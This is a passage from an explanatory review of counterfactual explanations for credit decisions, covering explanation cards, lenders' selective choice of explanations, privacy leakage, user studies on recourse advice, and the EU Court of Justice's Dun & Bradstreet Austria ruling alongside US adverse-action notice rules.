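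The integer programs described earlier can give the last kind of guarantee, because they can prove that no easier action exists among those the modeller allowed. Günther and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that no practical program gives it. Their reason is that the programs search by trial and error and stop at a file that is close enough.

"Uninformative" is also a narrower criticism than it sounds. The test measures what an explanation reveals about random people, while an applicant cares about the changes they can make to their own file. Someone who changes only their card balance stays on a line that the test ignores, so for them monotonicity is worth knowing. The theorem also assumes that features vary continuously, but many credit features are categories or whole numbers, so another person can have exactly the counterfactual's values. And if the lender promises to approve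 anyone who matches the counterfactual, the applicant can rely on it without knowing anything else about the model. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or finding faults in a program, but they object to relying on them for decisions about people.

### What an explanation card adds

Günther and colleagues propose that lenders do the extra analysis themselves and print the results beside the explanation. Their main example is a decision tree trained on South German Credit, a corrected version of the German credit data. The tree refuses an applicant who has no savings, and the counterfactual is a savings account with 100 DM (German marks). The table shows the rest of the card and the assumption each part addresses.

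| Assumption | Statement on the card |
|---|---|
| More of the same also works | The advice holds for any savings above 100 DM. |
| Other features may drift | It holds only while the applicant has no checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference. Changes in other features, such as job or number of dependants, may alter the decision. |
| Similar people get the same advice | Applicants under 26.5 with no checking account and less than 100 DM in savings get the same refusal and the same advice. |

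The plain counterfactual does not reveal the condition about the checking account. Barocas and colleagues described this kind of gap in 2019. If a lender advises someone to earn more and owe less, that person may change jobs to do so without knowing that the model also uses length of employment.

The researchers found the counterfactual with the DiCE software. The tree sorts applicants into groups by a series of questions about single features, so each group has clear boundaries. The researchers then used the boundaries of the approved group containing the counterfactual as the limits on the advice. To describe similar applicants, they selected those in the applicant's own group whom the same change would move into that approved group.

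This calculation guarantees approval inside the limits but doesn't show that the tree would refuse applicants outside them. Opening a checking account moves the applicant into another group, which the tree might also approve. The same is true of a tree that predicts whether people have a high income. The advice there is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25, which is guaranteed to work only if the person doesn't go beyond a master's degree. Readers of the card can't tell whether the tree would predict a lower income for someone with a doctorate or whether nobody checked.

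The German card also gives no limits for job or dependants, so the applicant can't tell which changes are safe. The age limit of 26.5 appears only in the description of similar applicants, so an applicant who is 26 can't tell whether the advice will still hold when they turn 27. The card's suggestion is to raise savings to 100 DM, but its guarantee covers only savings above 100 DM.

A single tree is the easiest case. With the many trees of a random forest, the approved regions are much harder to read off, and Günther and colleagues used a forest only to illustrate how irregular a model's boundary can be. For such models, the stable region may be too small for anyone to aim at. A card that reported this would still be useful, because it would warn the applicant not to count on the advice. Günther and colleagues haven't tested their cards on people. (The next section covers experiments that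 compare explanations giving ranges with those giving single values.)

### Whoever picks the explanation

Every refusal has many valid counterfactuals, and the lender decides which one the applicant sees. Barocas and colleagues argue that this gives lenders a new kind of power. A readable explanation has to leave out most of the model, and neither the law nor the technical proposals settle how to choose what to include.

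Interest rates are one of their examples. A counterfactual usually treats the decision as yes or no, but a lender also sets a price. Suppose the invented lender charges 18% to borrowers who score at least 1 and 10% to those who score at least 1.3. With card use at 40%, the applicant qualifies for the 18% rate. Repaying another $1,000 would lower card use to 30% and qualify the applicant for the 10% rate. On $10,000 borrowed for a year and repaid at the end, the lower rate saves $800 in interest. A lender that mentions only the 40% target has given a correct explanation, and it earns that $800 if the applicant stops there.

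A lender with good intentions would need to know about an applicant's health, family and plans to choose the most helpful counterfactual. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices.

Choosing the easiest change can also hide discrimination. A counterfactual that lists only things the applicant can change may suggest that the refusal was within their control when it depended mainly on race or sex. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, a lender whose model uses income, gender and years worked. He refuses Alice and writes that she would have got the loan with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and succeeds. But Alice would also have got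 the loan if her file had recorded her as male, with nothing else changed. Bob had said he prefers explanations with fewer changes, so by his own rule he should have sent her that explanation.

Hinns and colleagues call an explanation cherry-picked if it isn't the one the lender's ranking rule puts first among all those its models and search methods produce. This definition depends on the lender stating the rule honestly and in advance, but a lender can look at the explanations first and choose the rule afterwards.

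They illustrate this with a 30-year-old woman who has a temporary contract and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual is a man with an income of €28,000, and another is a woman of 31 with a permanent contract and an income of €26,000. The man differs from her in two features and the other woman in three, so a rule that favours few changes selects the man. On a scaled distance, the other woman is slightly closer, at 1.025 against 1.044. A lender that wants to avoid mentioning gender can therefore say that it ranks by distance, which is a respectable rule.

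An auditor would struggle to notice if someone avoided certain explanations. Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE with ten random seeds on records from a public income dataset. Their stated rule was to prefer explanations with the fewest changes, but they secretly avoided those that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who checked ten people would have found nothing wrong. Among 100 people, eight had received an explanation that was worse by the stated rule.

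In a larger test, Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of searches, each with one ordinary search and one that could not change the sensitive features. In 25 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the ordinary one, so the restriction can look like normal variation between runs. Even an auditor who has the lender's code can't see the explanations that the lender generated and threw away. The researchers conclude that rules about procedure would work better than detection afterwards, and that lenders should use standard, reproducible methods.

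An auditor who can query the model can test it more directly by changing the recorded sex in each file and counting how many decisions change. This test would have exposed Bob's model whichever explanation Alice received, but it wouldn't expose a model that relies instead on features closely related to sex.

Changing the model itself is another way to mislead people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) found in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* that someone can build an unfair model whose counterfactuals look fair. They showed this for several common search methods, including Wachter's and DiCE.

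### Showing more than one

Showing applicants several explanations could take the choice away from the lender. Wachter and colleagues suggested in 2017 that a range of different counterfactuals may help more than the single closest one. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) supports this with a case from Australian credit data, in which ten search algorithms gave widely varying explanations for one applicant. A lender that shows only one of the ten can easily pick the convenient one, while an applicant who sees several can choose a route that suits them. If Alice had received two explanations, and Bob had not chosen both, she might have learned about the role of gender.

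That condition is the weak point, because the lender usually chooses the longer list too. The lender can leave out every counterfactual that mentions gender, or send four that all depend on something the applicant can't change, as in the earlier Lending Club example.

A longer list of counterfactuals may also reveal little about the model. Günther and colleagues prove that if one ordinary counterfactual is uninformative for a class of complex models, any finite number of them is too. Each one shows the decision on one more file but not on the files in between. Their proof concerns only what can be known with certainty. Someone who sees 50 consistent examples can reasonably guess how the model treats similar files, and Günther and colleagues leave such probable inferences to later work.

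Stating a region limits the lender in a different way. Bob can't truthfully describe his advice as safe over a wide range if the model approves only a few files there, but he can still choose which counterfactual goes on the card. Suppose his model approves all men, but approves women only if they earn at least €35,000 and have worked for at least five years. Bob could write on the card that the advice holds above both figures and that gender makes no difference. This is true within that region, where the model approves everyone, but Alice would probably read it as a statement about the whole model.

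A full description of similar applicants would expose Bob, since the refusal and the advice apply only to women. But Günther and colleagues restricted their calculations to features a person might be able to change, and a lender that did the same could leave gender out. A rule for cards would therefore have to make them state every limit that separates the applicant from an approval, including those nobody can act on.

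Barocas and colleagues propose that the law should at least require lenders to disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's duty to act in a client's interest, which would bar lenders from choosing explanations for their own benefit. They would like researchers to follow refused borrowers over time and tell new applicants which routes worked for people like them.

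### Reasons to disclose little

As the first section mentioned, lenders want to protect trade secrets and worry that applicants will game the model. Barocas and colleagues expect companies with these worries to resist interactive tools that let people try out changes, although some exist, such as a credit score simulator from the American company Credit Karma. (How courts weigh trade secrets against explanations is a matter for the section on a refused phone contract.)

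Explanations can leak information about a model, as Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) show in *SoK*, a review of 25 studies of attacks that use explanations of many kinds. In some studies, explanations helped outsiders copy a model with fewer queries. In others, they helped outsiders learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or reconstruct private details. Oksuz and colleagues found no type of explanation that is always unsafe and no defence that always works. The risk depends on what the lender releases, who gets it and what they already know.

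Counterfactuals guaranteed to be the closest are especially revealing. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) shows that someone who can request enough of them can copy a model made of decision trees so that the copy makes exactly the same decisions. The guarantee makes a counterfactual informative for an applicant, but it also shows a competitor where the model's decision boundary lies. Explanation cards involve the same trade-off. If a lender's tree has 20 groups, 20 people with complete cards could reconstruct most of it.

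The other risk is to the people whose records trained the model. Some methods described earlier use real cases as counterfactuals. A consumer lender that used What-If would send one customer's complete figures, without their name, to another customer. This matters little for failing banks, because banks publish their accounts.

*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an outsider could tell, from a collection of released counterfactuals alone, whether someone's record was in the training data. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the scores were between 0.49 and 0.53 for the home-equity data, depending on how the counterfactuals were made, and between 0.60 and 0.69 for a smaller dataset of criminal defendants.

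Babaei and colleagues conclude that small datasets and realistic counterfactuals leak more. The evidence on size is clearer, because on the defendants' data the highest figure came from Wachter's search, which generates artificial records, not from the methods that use real people's records. The home-equity result is reassuring for a large lender, but an average can hide a few people who are easy to identify.

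Lenders can protect individual records with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the result barely depends on any one person's data. *Accurate, Explainable, and Private Models* (2023) applies it to recourse and tries to keep the model reasonably accurate, since more noise means more privacy but worse predictions. Differential privacy does little to protect a trade secret, because a competitor can copy a noisy model too.

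These findings give a lender more reason to withhold a tool that lets anonymous users test thousands of files than to withhold a fuller explanation from one identified applicant, because the tool exposes far more. A lender could reasonably refuse the tool and still send the card. It would have to accept that applicants can compare their cards, because Babaei and colleagues' attack needs only the counterfactuals that a lender has already released.

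People may also copy a lender's model to help applicants rather than to attack the lender. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (2025) points out that a reconstructed model would let people estimate their chances without formally applying. Where each application can lower an applicant's credit score, this would spare them some of the harm of being refused.

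## Whether people can use the explanations

The invented lender can give its advice to cut card use to 34% by describing either a single approved file or the region from the previous section (any income above $38,000, savings above $1,500 and card use below 35%). In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a region helps readers by giving people both kinds of explanation and measuring what they understood.

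### A point or a region

The researchers trained a random forest on four features from a public set of loan applications: the applicant's monthly income, a co-applicant's income, the loan amount and the repayment period. From the applications the model rejected, they picked 12 that needed a variety of changes. For each, a program called FACET produced a point (one value for every feature) and a region (a range for every feature). The model approves every application whose values all fall inside the ranges.

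The 252 participants were American adults whom the researchers recruited online and asked to imagine that a bank had rejected their application. Each saw only points or only regions, and saw them as a table, a sentence or a set of number lines. They then answered 12 questions, four of each of these kinds:

- **Changing a file.** Which of two changes is more likely to lead to approval, or would neither help?
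- **Predicting a decision.** How likely is the model to approve this new application, on a scale with four steps?
- **Keeping an approval.** Which feature of this approved application, if it changed slightly, would most likely lead to a rejection?

With the invented lender, a prediction question might describe an applicant with an income of $39,000, savings of $1,800 and card use of 33%. Someone who has seen the region can tell that the lender would approve this applicant, whose score is 1.14, but someone who has seen only the point has to guess, because they know the decision only for a slightly different file.

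| Measure | Region | Point | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (out of 12) | 9.24 | 5.46 | 47% |
| Self-rated understanding (out of 25) | 18.33 | 13.49 | 20% |
| Confident predictions (out of 4) | 2.17 | 1.31 | 15% |

The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores that comes from the type of explanation, after setting aside the effect of the presentation. By a common rule of thumb, 14% or more is a large effect. A prediction counted as confident if the participant chose "very likely" instead of "somewhat likely".

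People who saw points did little better than chance. Someone who guessed every answer would get about 4.3 right, if a prediction counts as correct whenever it is on the right side of the scale. Part of the gap between them and the people who saw regions comes from the questions. For those about keeping an approval, the researchers moved one value close to the end of its approved range, and only the people with regions could see where that range ended. The experiment therefore compares people who had more information with people who had less. It still shows that ordinary readers could handle four ranges at once, which was uncertain beforehand.

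The style of presentation had no clear effect on understanding, but it did affect speed. People took 6.0 minutes on average with number lines and 8.2 with sentences. The average with tables was 7.0 minutes, which was not reliably different from either. Presentation explained only about 4% of the variation in time. People were more confident with regions than with points when they read a table or a sentence, but not when they read number lines.

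More confident participants tended to answer more questions correctly. But self-rated understanding and confidence together accounted for only 24% of the variation in correct answers, so a confident applicant can still be wrong.

The written comments suggest why points caused trouble. Of the 125 people who saw points, 45 judged an application by how close its numbers were to the approved ones. This rule can wrongly suggest either approval or refusal. If the approved example is at the invented lender's threshold of 40% card use, an otherwise identical application with 41% is very close to it but is refused, while one with 0% is far from it but gets the loan. Of the 127 people who saw regions, 59 checked whether each value fell inside its range, and only 14 relied on distance.

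Many participants understood the advice but not the reason for it. The advice in some explanations was to earn less or borrow more, and 69 of 252 participants were confused about why approval would require particular values. A few suspected the lender of trying to push poorer people into debt. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that odd advice can have a sensible reason, such as a bank making no profit on small loans, but a counterfactual doesn't include that reason. Barocas and colleagues warned about this missing justification.

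The researchers told participants to ignore their own preferences and expectations. The scores therefore measure how well people read an explanation, whereas a real applicant also has to decide whether the advice suits their life.

### Knowing something the model doesn't

Suppose the invented applicant could move from part-time to full-time work and earn $60,000. If nothing else changed, card use of 73% would be enough, because 3.0 + 0.2 − 2.19 = 1.01, and reaching it would take $700 of repayments instead of $4,000. The lender doesn't know about the job, so its explanation covers only the card. A notice with the reason codes "proportion of card limit in use; income" would at least show the applicant that income matters, but not how much is needed.

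Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, studied this trade-off in three experiments about internships rather than loans. Participants acted as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had failed, and chose courses for them to take before applying again.

Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in each of four skills. Each course added one star, and a student could take up to four courses over three semesters. The model that accepted or rejected students computed a weighted sum of the stars, with weights of 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Every student needed at least three more stars, and seven combinations of courses would lead to acceptance.

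The counsellors' plans also had to work quickly, because the students were short of rent money and at risk of eviction. Counsellors earned a bonus of five cents if a plan succeeded after two semesters, one cent if it took three, and nothing if it failed. The model did not include the timetable or the rent, which represent the personal circumstances missing from a lender's data.

The researchers varied the timetable. On an aligned timetable, a student could complete any of the seven combinations in two semesters. On a misaligned timetable, the courses in the counterfactual took three semesters, and only one of the seven combinations took two. The third experiment also had a semi-aligned timetable, in which one of two counterfactuals took two semesters and the other took three.

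About 100 people took part in each experiment, and each of them worked with two types of explanation on every timetable. The counterfactual was the most similar résumé that the model would accept. The reason codes listed the three skills with the largest weights, in order. The feature attributions showed the weights of all four skills as bars, without numbers.

| Experiment | Explanation | Accepted | Semesters, aligned | Semesters, semi-aligned | Semesters, misaligned |
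|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | – | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | – | 2.47 |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | – | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | – | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.36 |

The researchers had expected a counterfactual to get more students accepted than reason codes, because it names an exact target. In the first experiment, it got about as many accepted. Successful plans based on the counterfactual were slightly faster on aligned timetables but much slower on misaligned ones, where they averaged 2.90 semesters. Since every successful plan took either two or three semesters, roughly nine in ten of these took three, compared with about half of those based on reason codes.

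Most participants copied the counterfactual even when it made the student wait. With reason codes, participants mentioned time more often in their comments, and many skipped the most important skill if its courses came too late. Some participants with two counterfactuals felt they had to follow one of them, although a faster combination existed.

Feature attributions, which add detail to the reason codes, didn't help. Acceptance was about the same, and plans on misaligned timetables took slightly longer. Some people waited for courses in one skill because they saw that it counted almost twice as much as the others.

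### Two counterfactuals instead of one

The third experiment had a mixed result. People were accepted far more often with two counterfactuals than with reason codes. They were also accepted faster on the semi-aligned timetable, where they picked the option that fitted. On the misaligned timetable, where neither option fitted, almost all the successful plans took three semesters.

The averages for semesters include only successful plans, so they need to be read with the acceptance rates. If acceptance was about the same on every timetable, 88 of 100 plans based on two counterfactuals on a misaligned timetable would succeed, but only about 4 of them in two semesters. Of 100 plans based on reason codes, 72 would succeed, about 46 of them in two semesters. If a failed plan is worth nothing, reason codes are better when a quick success is worth more than about 1.4 times a slow one, and the bonus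 made it worth five times as much. Counterfactuals would be better for a borrower who can wait but can't risk another refusal on their credit record.

Other evidence favours showing several counterfactuals. In *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023) ran a laboratory study with 112 people and a loan application. They worried that several examples would confuse readers, so they designed a screen that helps people compare them. They found that people who saw several counterfactuals understood the decision better and were more satisfied than people who saw one.

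Neither study shows how much a second counterfactual helps someone planning a new application. Upadhyay and colleagues compared two counterfactuals with reason codes, not with a single counterfactual. The acceptance rate for one counterfactual (78.5%) comes from a different group. The rate for reason codes alone ranged from 72.3% to 79.2% across the three experiments, so a ten-point gap between groups is only a rough guide to the benefit of a second counterfactual.

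A region would not have solved the counsellors' problem either. The invented lender's region covers only card use below 35%, so it excludes the applicant with the full-time job and card use of 73%, even though the lender would approve the loan. Regions help people whose figures drift while they follow the advice, but people who can't follow the advice at all need a different way to get approved.

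### What people prefer

At the end of each experiment, Upadhyay and colleagues asked participants which explanation they preferred. When the alternative was one counterfactual, 26% chose reason codes, compared with 24% when it was feature attributions and 25% when it was two counterfactuals. Those who preferred counterfactuals liked the exact numbers and found the task easier. The researchers suspect that people dislike reason codes because the codes require more thought, which may also be why the codes led to better plans. A lender that chose its notices by customer satisfaction could therefore choose a format that serves some customers worse.

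In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) studied whether explanations make decisions seem fair. They wrote fictional cases about loans, car insurance, promotions and other decisions, and explained each in one of four ways. The explanation listed how much each factor counted, gave the change in each factor that would have altered the decision, described a similar past customer, or gave statistics about people in the same groups. The second kind, which they called sensitivity, is much like a set of counterfactuals.

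In interviews with 19 people in a British city, some welcomed the sensitivity explanations. One participant said of a refused borrower that the lender was right to "reject him, but give him alternatives". Another found the exact figures arbitrary and "mean". The researchers also ran two online experiments. In one, 325 people saw either a single style of explanation throughout or no explanation, and the style made little difference to how fair the decisions seemed. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles for the same person, and the style did make a difference. Decisions explained by comparison with a similar past customer seemed least fair, and consistently less fair than those with a sensitivity explanation.

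A refused applicant usually gets one notice, so the first experiment is closer to real lending, although Binns and colleagues note that people who apply to several lenders may compare explanations. The explanations were invented, and the refusals had no consequences for the participants. An explanation that scores well on this kind of test can also make an unfair decision seem fair, which is what Bob, the lender in the previous section who hid his model's use of gender, would want.

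### Advice based on a person's own details

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, ran a study that was closer to a real refusal. They recruited 362 Japanese workers who were interested in a car loan and had no other loans. Participants submitted details of their job, education and housing, waited two weeks, and received a refusal with five plans for getting approved. They rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation of the refusal, and again on whether they would carry it out.

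Search methods assume that people prefer the smallest change, and the researchers tested this with 1,738 ratings. The size of the change had no effect on whether people found a plan reasonable, but people were most willing to act on the smallest changes. Their willingness fell as the changes grew, then levelled off. Shortening a plan from ten changes to nine would therefore do little to persuade someone to try it, but cutting it to one or two might.

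People often found small changes too trivial to explain a refusal. One participant was told to telework two to four hours a day instead of two hours or less, and gave the plan the lowest rating. Some people who received long lists of changes concluded that they had fallen far short and accepted the refusal.

These doubts were justified. The mock lender refused everyone because the loan equalled a third of their yearly income and the limit was a quarter, but it didn't disclose this. The researchers built the plans from the profiles of people who earned a third more, but left income out so that it wouldn't dominate the answers. As a result, none of the listed changes addressed the reason for the refusal. The experiment therefore measures how people react to advice of different lengths, and its reasonableness ratings may be weak evidence of how people would rate true explanations. Participants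 also only said what they would do, which takes no effort.

### Clear targets or room to choose

Defenders of counterfactuals can point out that they set clear targets and have helped people understand a model in some experiments. In one experiment that Upadhyay and colleagues review, people who saw counterfactuals predicted a system's decisions better than people who got no explanation, but no better than people who were told the causes of its decisions. In another experiment with the same task, people made better decisions of their own with counterfactuals than with causal explanations. Targets also helped the career counsellors when the timetable allowed them, and two targets helped more students get accepted than a ranked list did.

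Critics argue that advice can fit the model without fitting the person's life. Upadhyay and colleagues think the misaligned timetable is the more realistic one, because no lender knows everything that matters to an applicant. They describe their result as proof that counterfactuals can lead to worse outcomes. The result is good evidence of this, but because they designed the timetables themselves, it can't show how often advice conflicts with people's lives in practice. Participants were also planning for an imaginary student, with a simple model and artificial data. Someone facing their own eviction might look harder for a faster route.

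The reason codes in these experiments were better than those most borrowers receive. They ranked the skills by how much one course would add to the score, and a student could improve every skill on the list. But the lists Cheon and colleagues produced with SHAP often contained no feature that could have reversed the refusal on its own. Applicants with lists like those would probably do worse than the career counsellors did.

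The best format also depends on the reader's job. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) put people in a role like a loan officer's, judging applications with help from an AI system.

Participants understood counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on feature importance. This may be because a loan officer wants to know whether the system's estimate is right, while a refused applicant wants to know what to do next.

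One way to settle the dispute is to ask applicants about their circumstances before advising them. GAM Coach, an interactive tool, lets people set limits on each feature and say how hard each would be to change. According to Upadhyay and colleagues, users preferred its personalised plans to the default ones. *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) reports that people liked controlling the plans but sometimes found counterintuitive ones confusing. A tool like this could have told the invented applicant about the $700 route, if the applicant had mentioned the job.

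### Evidence from real borrowers

Upadhyay and colleagues cite a survey of more than 100 methods for generating counterfactuals, which found that researchers had tested only 21% with users. Even researchers who study borrowers' personal preferences often have to make them up. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) adapts advice to what each borrower is willing to change, but the researchers had no feedback from real users and drew the preferences at random from distributions they had chosen.

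*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) examines whether AI models could stand in for human participants. One of its tests adapts an experiment in which Japanese participants rated plans after a mock loan refusal. The researchers didn't have the original materials, so they generated 200 plans for 39 rejected applicants in the German credit data. Such a test can show whether a model's ratings follow the same pattern as people's, but not what a refused borrower would do, because the human ratings are only stated intentions.

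No published field study appears to have followed refused borrowers who received counterfactual explanations, acted on them and applied again. The credit-scoring specialists and finance practitioners in earlier sections judged explanations as experts, not as people affected by the decision. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) reports a field experiment with student-loan borrowers, but it studied credit scores rather than counterfactuals, and the borrowers were not refused applicants.

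The closest evidence on reapplying comes from hiring. *Improving Applicants' Reactions to Rejection Letters* reports two studies with imagined scenarios and a field experiment that varied the explanation in rejection letters. Applicants who learned that outside conditions had forced a hiring freeze were more than twice as likely to apply again. That explanation contained no advice on how to improve, and it may have worked because applicants could see that the rejection wasn't their fault. A rise in reapplications alone therefore wouldn't prove that an explanation contained useful advice.

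A lender could run the missing experiment by randomly sending refused applicants different notices and recording who reapplies, who gets a loan and who repays it. It would have to count everyone who received a notice. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people with a counterfactual reapply and 150 get a loan, while 100 of 1,000 people with reason codes reapply and 80 get a loan. Then 15% of the people who received a counterfactual get a loan, against 8% of those who received reason codes. Counting only the people who reapplied would make reason codes look better, with a success rate of 80% against 75%.

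## A refused phone contract and the right to an explanation

In the experiments, researchers decided what each participant would read, but in ordinary business the company decides what to tell people, within legal limits. The leading European ruling on those limits concerns a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that people can demand an explanation of how a company used their data to reach an automated credit score. It added that a company might meet this duty by stating how different data would have changed the result.

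### Ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, whom the court calls CK. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had calculated an automated score that rated CK as not creditworthy. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to provide this information.

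The company went to court, arguing that it had told CK enough and that the rest was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this did not let CK understand how the company had arrived at the score. Dun & Bradstreet sent nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the company had met its obligations. CK challenged that decision, and the Viennese court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

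If the invented lender replied that income, savings and card use had equal weight, the applicant still wouldn't know how many points an income of $40,000 earns or how many points they need for approval, so they couldn't tell whether the refusal was a mistake.

Dun & Bradstreet's reply may also have been wrong. The score it showed CK indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that CK could not afford €10 a month. The Viennese court worried that a right to information would be useless if a company could supply false information that nobody could check.

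That court had also appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that CK needed: the personal data the company used (such as date of birth, address and sex), the formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges of data that get the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

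### What the company has to explain

The Court of Justice, which did not adopt the expert's list, held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data, briefly and in a form the person can understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they must also be able to tell how the company used it. Complex calculations do not exempt a company from this duty.

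Legal scholars had disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, as Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025) describe in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*. The words "explanation of the decision" appear only in a recital, part of the law's non-binding preamble. Sandra Wachter, who proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, and other colleagues read the law as requiring only general information, given in advance, about how a system works. Others read it as giving people a right to an explanation of the individual decision. The court sided with the second group, reasoning that people can't properly use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

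Sending the applicant a complex algorithm or a detailed description of its every step is not enough, because neither is short or easy to understand. An applicant could work out why they were refused from the invented lender's short formula, but few people could do so from the hundreds of decision trees in a gradient boosting model.

The ruling does not forbid companies from sending formulas or weights along with a plain explanation. In *Explaining Explainability*, Bauer, Gill and colleagues (2025) think the right could in principle extend to a model's learned parameters if these help the person understand and contest the result. Lui and colleagues want a British law that would give refused borrowers the bank's criteria and weightings. Weights alone may not help much, since the career counsellors in the previous section made no better plans with weights than with reason codes.

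### The remark about different data

The court said that, for a score like CK's, the Viennese court "could, inter alia," (among other things) accept a statement of how far a variation in the personal data would have led to a different result. Bauer and colleagues read this as a reference to counterfactual explanations. Under this remark, a national court may accept a counterfactual, but companies don't have to provide one. A company can also comply by explaining its decision well in another way, so a refused customer can't insist on a counterfactual.

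Several kinds of explanation would fit the remark. The invented lender could write, "Had your card use been 40%, we would have approved your loan." It could instead say that every 10 points of card use change the score by 0.3 and that the applicant's score was 1.2 too low, or describe a region of approved files, as an explanation card does.

A counterfactual alone may not meet the ruling's other requirements, because the applicant must learn which data the lender used, and the sentence about card use leaves out income and savings. A safer notice would read: "We used your income, your savings and your card use. If your income and savings had been the same and your card use 40%, we would have approved your loan."

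The court's purpose also differs from that of most methods in the earlier sections, which are designed to find recourse and so leave out features a person can't change. The court wants people to be able to contest a decision, and to do that CK might need a counterfactual that named date of birth or sex.

A counterfactual would also have exposed the contradiction in CK's case. Dun & Bradstreet could not have written a sensible one for the score it showed CK, because that score already indicated very good credit standing. The court held that CK can obtain the credit profile that the company made for the operator. If that profile differed from the score CK received, the company must explain why.

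The ruling leaves one of the Viennese court's worries partly unresolved. CK can check whether the company holds correct personal data, because the GDPR gives everyone access to their own data. But CK can't submit altered files to the model, so a customer would struggle to detect a false counterfactual without help from an authority or a court.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice held that EU law rules out such a blanket exception, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much of it the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

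This procedure weakens one argument for counterfactuals, that they let a company explain itself without revealing its model. The company can no longer refuse everything by claiming secrecy. But a company that gives a counterfactual still reveals little, so it has less to argue about before a judge. Outsiders can copy a model from many counterfactuals, as described earlier, but this is a concern mainly when one person can collect a large number of them.

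Bauer and colleagues expect scoring companies to assume that whatever they tell one customer will soon become public. They propose a trusted intermediary between consumers and scoring companies to produce the explanations. It might also make it harder for a lender to choose the most convenient counterfactual, although it would need access to the model.

The Court of Justice interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute itself, so it left the Viennese court to determine what explanation Dun & Bradstreet had to give CK. Its interpretation also binds other national courts that face the same question.

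### What American lenders must say

The American rules are older. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must give a refused applicant either the specific principal reasons or a notice of the right to ask for them. This duty applies whether a model or a loan officer made the decision, whereas the right in the Austrian case covers only decisions made without human involvement.

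Congress wanted these notices to teach applicants something. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes the history of the 1976 amendments, which gives the applicant's "short residence in the area" as an example of a useful reason. But under the official interpretation by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency, a lender can write just "length of residence", without saying that it was short.

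The interpretation is stricter about accuracy than about detail. The reasons must describe factors the lender actually scored, even those, such as the age of a car, that an applicant can't connect to repayment. The lender must include every principal reason. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the notice must name it. The second invented lender, which refuses anyone with card use below 20%, would have to name card use when it applied that rule. It would not have to mention the rule to the invented applicant, whom it refused for a low score.

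Under these requirements, a lender that sends only a counterfactual can break the law even if the counterfactual is true. "Had your savings been $14,000, we would have approved your loan" leaves out card use, which was clearly a principal reason for the refusal. The reason codes "proportion of card limit in use; income" would probably satisfy the American rule but not the European one, because they don't show how the lender used the figures.

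An American notice can also contain two sets of reasons. A lender that uses a credit score from another company must disclose the score and up to four factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. According to the CFPB, the lender must still give its own reasons for refusing the loan. An applicant may therefore read that many recent inquiries lowered their score and that the lender refused them because of their income.

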